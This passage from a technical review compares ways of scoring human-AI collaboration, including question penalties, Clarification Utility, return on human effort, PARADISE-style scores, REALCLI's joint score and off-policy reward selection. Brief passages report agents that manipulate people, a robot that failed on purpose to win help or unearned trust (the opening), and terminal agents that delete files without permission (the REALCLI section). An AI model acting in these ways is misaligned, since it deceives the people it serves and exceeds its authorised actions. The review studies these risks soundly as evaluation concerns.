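Better predictions also make it easier for the agent to manipulate the person, so the designer has to limit how the agent may influence them. The table-clearing robot failed on purpose only after Chen and colleagues added deliberate failure to its available actions, and leaving that action out is simpler than finding a penalty large enough to deter it. The designer can remove the incentive to build unearned trust by setting the robot's penalty for a takeover no higher than the burden the takeover places on the person.

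## How the designs are evaluated

A training reward can show whether training worked, but not whether the designer chose the right penalty. If success is worth 1 and each question carries a penalty of 0.1, an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and asks one question every two tasks has an average reward of 0.75. Raising the penalty to 0.3 lowers that average to 0.65, even if the agent behaves the same way and the person answers the same number of questions.

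Scoring two agents with the same training reward also doesn't show which is better for the team. If one was trained with a penalty of 0.1 and the other with 0.3, each should win when the designer scores both with the penalty it was trained on. Any other result means that training failed to find the best policy. Which agent is better for the team depends on how much a question burdens the person, and a training reward reflects that burden only if someone measured it first. Shaping terms, such as the Spot robot's bonus for useful help, make the reward even less suitable as a measure.

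Evaluators therefore need measures that do not come from training. Many of these still combine task success and human effort into one number, which implicitly sets how much task success must improve to justify asking the human a question, even if nobody chose that tradeoff.

### One comparison under several measures

Suppose a designer has three agents. Agent N never asks questions and succeeds on 60% of tasks. Agent A asks 0.5 questions per task and succeeds on 80%. Agent B asks one question per task and succeeds on 90%. The table shows five ways to score them.

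| Measure | N | A | B | Best agent | Implied price of a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success minus 0.1 per question | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | B | 0.10 |
| Success minus 0.3 per question | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | A | 0.30 |
| Standardised success minus standardised questions | −0.11 | 0.27 | −0.16 | A | 0.31 |
| Clarification Utility | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.45 | N | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Success per question | undefined | 1.60 | 0.90 | A or none | 0.90 to 1.60 |

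The implied price is the increase in the success rate that would exactly make up for one more question per task. If a measure $f$ depends on the success rate $s$ and the number of questions per task $q$, the price is

$$-\frac{\partial f/\partial q}{\partial f/\partial s}.$$

When a measure is success minus a fixed penalty for human help, the penalty is the weight given to that help. B is best when the penalty is below 0.2, A when it is between 0.2 and 0.4, and N when it is above 0.4. The other measures produce different winners because they weight help differently, and none of those weights comes from the person who answers the questions.

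### Dividing success by effort

Clarification Utility is the measure that He and colleagues introduced with PACT, their household robot. They divide the number of steps with correct assistance by the number of steps plus the number of questions, which gives

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}.$$

The measure counts a question the same as an extra step in which the robot achieves nothing. Each step in the tests represents an hour of the person's day, so a short question counts as much as an hour without useful help.

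To keep the utility $s/(1+q)$ constant, an agent's success rate must rise by an amount equal to that utility for each additional question per task. The required rise is 0.10 for an agent that succeeds on 10% of tasks without asking, and 0.90 for one that succeeds on 90%. The person's effort is the same in both cases, so there is no obvious reason for the required rise to be nine times as large. An agent that succeeds with probability $s_0$ alone must reach a success rate of $s_0(1+q)$ to keep the same utility when it asks $q$ questions per task. For agent N, that means 90% at half a question per task and an impossible 120% at one question. If an agent succeeds alone more than half the time, asking one question per task always lowers its utility.

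He and colleagues report that asking improved both accuracy and utility compared with a robot that never asked. Because the measure penalises questions so heavily, this result is stronger evidence for their method than a gain in accuracy alone would be. The measure is less useful for choosing between capable agents, because it will usually favour the one that asks least.

With robot fleets, the scarce resource is usually the time of a few remote operators. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure called return on human effort,

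$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{F}\cdot\frac{\sum_t r_t}{1 + \sum_t h_t}\right],$$

where $M$ is the number of people, $F$ is the number of robots, $r_t$ is the reward of the whole fleet at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the number of people helping a robot at that step. Counting time is an improvement on counting requests, since a two-minute rescue and a twenty-minute one no longer look alike. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

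That 1 has an odd effect because the formula adds it once per run, not once per task. If each question takes one unit of time and each agent does 100 tasks, then before scaling by $M/F$, N scores 60, A scores 1.57 and B scores 0.89. After 1,000 tasks, N scores 600, while A and B have barely changed. Similarly, a fleet that earned a total reward of 50 without help would score twice as high as one that earned 5,000 with 200 steps of help. In the fleet simulations, a robot that falls over stays down until a person resets it, so a fleet without help would earn very little, but the measure could still rank it first.

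Hoque and colleagues tested ways of assigning people to robots, both in simulation with 100 robots and on four real arms with two remote operators. Their method achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives. The ratio does not show how much of the gain came from robots achieving more and how much from people working less, and someone planning staffing would need to know both.

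### Comparing each session with the average

PARADISE, which Walker and colleagues introduced in 1997, evaluates spoken-dialogue systems by their task success and their dialogue costs, such as the number of turns. It puts these measures on a common scale, then subtracts the weighted costs from the weighted success. Designers choose the weights that best predict users' satisfaction ratings, so they don't have to guess how much to penalize each turn. This assumes that users are more satisfied when they get good results with little effort.

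Recent evidence casts doubt on that condition. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, adapted PARADISE to people who work with language models. They score each session as

$$P = z(\text{quality}) - z(\text{cost}),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for the same task. Quality is a language model's rating of the finished work, which agreed fairly well with ratings by two of the researchers. Cost is the number of tokens the user wrote plus half the number the agent wrote, because reading is usually faster than writing. The data cover 184 completed sessions of travel planning, table analysis and literature review, and 42 sessions in which people made a chart from a set of chat logs.

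Sessions with equally good results took very different amounts of effort. Among the travel plans in the highest quality group, the shortest session took 854 tokens and the longest 60,324, about 70 times as many. Users' ratings mostly did not reflect such differences. Imai and colleagues compared six kinds of rating with effort while holding quality constant, and only one, overall satisfaction in the first three tasks, was reliably lower in sessions that took more effort (a correlation of −0.24). In the chart task, users were more confident in their results after sessions that took more effort (+0.41), so a designer who fitted PARADISE's weights to confidence would reward long conversations. Satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.03 with the rated quality of the work, so weights fitted to it would penalise effort but hardly reward good work.

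Imai and colleagues avoid fitted weights by giving standardised quality and standardised cost equal weight. This still implies a penalty per question, which depends on how much quality and cost vary across sessions. For agents N, A and B, the implied penalty is 0.31 per question, and A scores highest. A fourth agent that asks ten questions per task and succeeds on 90% of tasks is worse than B, which achieves the same success with one question. But including it increases the spread in the number of questions so much that the implied penalty falls to 0.03, and B overtakes A. The choice between A and B should not depend on whether the comparison includes an agent that nobody would choose.

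Standardising within each task is well justified because longer sessions tended to produce better work in the literature reviews (a correlation of +0.55) but worse work in the chart task (−0.48). A single penalty on length across both tasks would discourage useful discussion in the literature reviews. But standardising also means the average session always scores zero, so the measure cannot show whether everyone is wasting time on a task.

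The study also compared the most and least productive quarters of sessions. The agent asked probing questions in 44% of its turns in the productive sessions and 27% in the unproductive ones, but the number of such questions per session was the same, about 1.8. Productive sessions were shorter, partly because the score penalises length, so the same number of questions made up a larger share of their turns. The more informative difference is that users had to correct misunderstandings almost four times as often in the unproductive sessions (0.83 times per session against 0.22). This fits the idea that early questions prevent later corrections, but the sessions were not an experiment, and harder requests could have caused both the corrections and the extra length.

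### Multiplying success by collaboration quality

An agent can finish a task with few questions and still collaborate badly, for example by deleting files without permission. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLI*, tested for this with 101 tasks for agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. In one mode, the agent receives complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals the instructions gradually, changes some requirements and decides whether to authorise risky actions. The joint score is

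$$J = R \times S,$$

where $R$ is the share of tasks completed with the scripted user and $S$ is a score for collaboration. $S$ averages five areas, including how well the user can redirect the agent and whether the agent respects limits on what it may do.

Claude Opus 5 with a program called Terminus-2 was the best of the 33 combinations of model and control software. It completed 62.4% of tasks and scored 60.2% for collaboration, which multiply to a joint score of 37.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex software completed 49.5% of tasks but scored only 17.1% for collaboration, so its joint score was 8.5%. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them keeps a high completion rate from hiding poor collaboration.

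This score has no direct penalty for asking a question, so a question affects it only through the tasks completed and the collaboration checks passed. The trade-off between these two parts also varies by agent. Losing one percentage point of collaboration offsets a gain of about one point in task success for the Claude agent and almost three for the GPT agent. The same change to a penalty could therefore raise one agent's joint score and lower another's.

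Multiplying two averages also hides whether success and good collaboration occur in the same runs. An agent that completes half its tasks and collaborates well in half its runs scores 25%, whether these are the same runs or entirely different ones. More directly, Liu and colleagues report that 91% of successful runs with the scripted user failed at least one collaboration check. With the Claude Code software, 46.8% of runs with the scripted user succeeded, so about 4% would have both completed the task and passed every check.

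The rules for calculating $S$ are also strict. A type of situation counts as passed only if the agent handles it perfectly at least 75% of the time, so an agent at 74% on every type would score 0, and one at 76% would score 100%. A small improvement from a better reward could leave $S$ unchanged or raise it sharply. The raw pass rates would be more useful for comparing penalties.

### What to report instead of one number

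The most useful summary of agents N, A and B is the trade-off curve, which consists of three pairs of numbers. Readers can then decide how much weight to give each question, whereas a single score would have fixed that weight for them. If a success saves the person ten minutes and a failure does no further harm, a one-minute question counts as 0.1 of a success, and B is the best agent. A is best if a question takes three minutes, and N is best if it takes five.

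The curve should come from retraining the agent at several values of λ. Rescoring one trained agent at several values changes its reward but not the number of questions it asks. Retraining also reveals sudden jumps, such as an agent that goes from ten overrides per game to none, and settings where training fails. Measuring success under a limit on help, such as the pass rates that Yao and colleagues reported for one or two submitted answers, adds a point to the curve at a known level of effort. Measures of question quality such as Ask-F1 can then help explain why one curve is better than another.

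Average success can also hide tasks that fail because of human involvement. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 397 tasks in six areas, first alone and then with a simulated human partner who could answer questions, comment on drafts and authorise actions. It reports a rescue rate: of the tasks an agent failed alone, the share it completed with the partner. The published percentages for GPT-4.1 imply the following numbers of tasks.

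| Area | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with partner | Rescued | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Coding | 115 | 45 | 60 | 24 | 9 |
| Research | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The partner rescued 73 tasks, but the agent also failed 22 that it had solved alone. In the airline tasks, the rescue rate was positive even though the agent did worse overall. A report that gives the rescue rate should also give the number of tasks lost. Wu and colleagues report both gains and losses when comparing two levels of human involvement on the coding and research tasks. When the simulated partner volunteered information at a fixed point instead of waiting for the agent, the agent gained 27 tasks and lost 13.

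Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the agent attempted each task only once in each condition. Chance may also explain some of the changes in the RealCLI tests. Success rates with and without the scripted user were nearly equal, at 46.8% and 47.4%, but 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success and 18.5% changed from success to failure. Running the agent alone twice on each task would show how many outcomes change by chance.

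In HAS-Bench, the amount of human involvement did not reliably indicate how much it helped. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the partner take 41% of the steps in coding tasks but solved no more of them than it had alone. GPT-4.1 gained most in research, where the partner took only 20% of the steps. The models in this study are much less capable than current ones, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4.1 also played the human partner and judged the results, which might have favoured the agent that used GPT-4.1.

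A direct measure of benefit is how much work the person no longer has to do. Freedman, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, define a robot's helpfulness as the cost of the task for the person alone minus the cost for the team. In their example, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone, but the team needs six because the robot preheats the oven and fetches things in the meantime, so the robot's helpfulness is 3, or 33% of the original cost. A clumsy robot can have negative helpfulness. If the person cannot do the task alone, the original cost is infinite and the measure can't show how good the help is, so it is unsuitable for evaluating a robot that feeds someone with paralysed arms.

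Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Assistance Without Interruption*, used a similar measure for a household robot that may never interrupt. The robot knows the person's planned steps and has to decide what to do and when, such as bringing a knife to the counter before the person needs it. The number of human steps saved is

$$H_{\text{saved}} = H_{\text{alone}} - H_{\text{assisted}},$$

counted in small simulator actions such as moving or picking something up. On seven test tasks, their method saved 29.4 steps on average and the household task succeeded 95% of the time. The best method based on prompting GPT-4 saved 20.1 steps with 91.7% success. On a task of slicing a tomato, choosing the action first and its timing separately cut the saving from 29 steps to 19.

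Steps saved should be reported with the success rate, because a person who gives up early also takes fewer steps. Long tasks offer more steps to save, so the percentage of steps saved is easier to compare across tasks. Freedman and colleagues warn that if the measure counts only the person's costs, a robot that does everything scores best, even when the person would like to do part of the work. Zhang and colleagues tested their robot with a scripted human that never changed its plan or found the robot in the way, so the results show how many steps a robot could save but not whether people would feel helped.

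An evaluator has to ask people about workload and trust. Workload ratings can reveal effort that a count of requests misses, as they did in the Spot study. Comparing trust ratings with the agent's reliability can reveal over-trust.

### Choosing a reward from recorded data

Retraining an agent for every candidate reward and testing each version with people takes a lot of time and computing. A quicker first step is off-policy evaluation, which uses recordings of one policy to estimate how well another would do. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often. If the recorded policy asked for help 1% of the time in some situation and the new one would ask 50% of the time, each recorded request counts 50 times. After three such decisions in a row, the weight is 125,000, so the estimate can depend on a handful of episodes. Another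 method trains a network on the recordings to predict the new policy's future reward. Its estimates are steadier but can be wrong where the recordings contain few examples.

In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used off-policy estimates of return to choose a reward function. They estimated the returns of a known good policy and a known bad policy under each candidate reward, then chose the reward that separated the two most clearly.

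The first test of the approach used Lunar Lander. Both estimation methods correctly ranked three policies, one random and two trained by playing the game. They also correctly ranked three policies trained from recordings, but both put the wrong policy first when all six were ranked together. The second method also estimated returns of more than 9,200 for policies whose true returns ranged from −211 to 139. Its estimates may be useful for ranking similar policies, but a designer could not use them to judge whether a gain in task success was worth asking the human an extra question.

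The test of reward selection in Lunar Lander shows very little. The average difference between the good and bad policies was about $10^{-16}$ under every candidate reward, which is rounding error. This would happen if the researchers had rescaled each policy's returns to an average of zero before comparing them. They preferred the game's full reward because it gave the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. But all four divergences were below 0.00004, and identical distributions have a divergence of 0.

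The second test used NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simulation in which a person tracks a target, watches gauges, manages fuel and answers radio calls at once. An assistant can take over one of the four tasks. Singh and colleagues used recordings of nine people to compare three rewards. The first subtracts points for poor performance, for leaving the person idle and for using automation. The second gives points for the opposite behaviour, and the third is a weighted sum of the first two.

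| | Penalties only | Rewards only | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between good and bad policy | 2.10 | 2.17 | 2.14 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The researchers' rule was to choose the reward with the largest difference, which was the second. They chose the third, which had the largest divergence. The values are so close that the choice hardly matters, and the method gives no strong reason to prefer any of the three.

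The bad policy in this test acted at random, and almost any sensible reward can distinguish a trained assistant from that. Choosing a penalty means deciding between two good policies that use different amounts of help. Suppose the good policy is agent B, and the bad one also asks one question per task but succeeds on only 10% of tasks. Their rewards differ by 0.8 whatever the penalty per question, λ, because both agents lose the same amount. Testing whether a reward separates good policies from bad ones can expose a reward that ignores the task, but here it gives no information about λ. To learn about λ, the designer would need to ask people whether they prefer A or B, and could then keep the values of λ that rank the two as people do.

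Singh and colleagues then tested an assistant trained with the chosen reward. Nineteen people each worked with a rule-based assistant and with one of two learned versions. The version trained only on recordings led to smaller tracking errors than the rule-based assistant (24.1 pixels against 26.2) and faster responses to faulty gauges (9.1 seconds against 12.4). The rule-based assistant led to a lower failure rate in fuel management (5.4% against 10.2%). These results show that a reward chosen from recordings can produce a usable assistant, but not that the selection method helped, since nobody worked with an assistant trained on either of the rejected rewards.

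### What a test of a penalty needs

To find out what a penalty does, researchers have to train the same agent under several penalty schemes, changing nothing else. People then have to work with each version, because simulated users do not get tired or annoyed unless someone programs them to. The table compares some of the studies described so far with this standard.

| Study | Schemes compared | Role of people |
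|---|---|---|
| *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* | Three forms of limit, each at several settings | None, since all the players were programs |
| Sun and colleagues | Several combinations of reward terms | Tested one trained version, the untrained agent and GPT-5 |
| Singh and colleagues | Three rewards, on recorded data | Tested one reward against a rule-based assistant |
| Jiang and colleagues | One reward | Tested learned alerts, fixed alerts and no alerts |
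| *Res-HIL* | With and without a takeover penalty, on one task | Supervised the robot during training |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | With and without a bonus for corrections | Supervised the robot during training |
| Feng and colleagues | Three sizes of a fixed penalty | Worked with the agent at each size |

Studies that test many reward schemes tend to have few people, and studies with people tend to test one scheme against something quite different. Feng and colleagues come closest to a proper test, but they varied only the size of the penalty, not its form. The robot experiments by Teegavarapu and colleagues and in *Res-HIL* isolate a single reward term, so they are more informative about that term than most larger studies. But they measure how well the robot learned, and the people in them were there to train it.

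Researchers also need to choose the main measure before they see the results. In the assistant study by Singh and colleagues, the ranking of the designs depended on the measure. During the sessions, people gave the assistant trained only on recordings the highest average trust rating, 3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the version that kept learning during use and 3.04 for the rule-based assistant. In the questionnaire afterwards, the assistant trained only on recordings scored lowest for working reliably, at 3.11, and the version that kept learning scored highest, at 3.9. That version also had the highest workload score, at 65.2, compared with 61.4 for the rule-based assistant and 55.8 for the one trained only on recordings. A researcher who chose the main measure after seeing these results could make a case for either learned version.

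The test also has to be large enough. A study needs about 200 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, such as those of agents A and B. Twenty people doing ten tasks with each agent would reach that number, but results from the same person tend to be similar, so the study would probably need more people. To test whether people tire of the questions, it would also have to run for longer than a single session.
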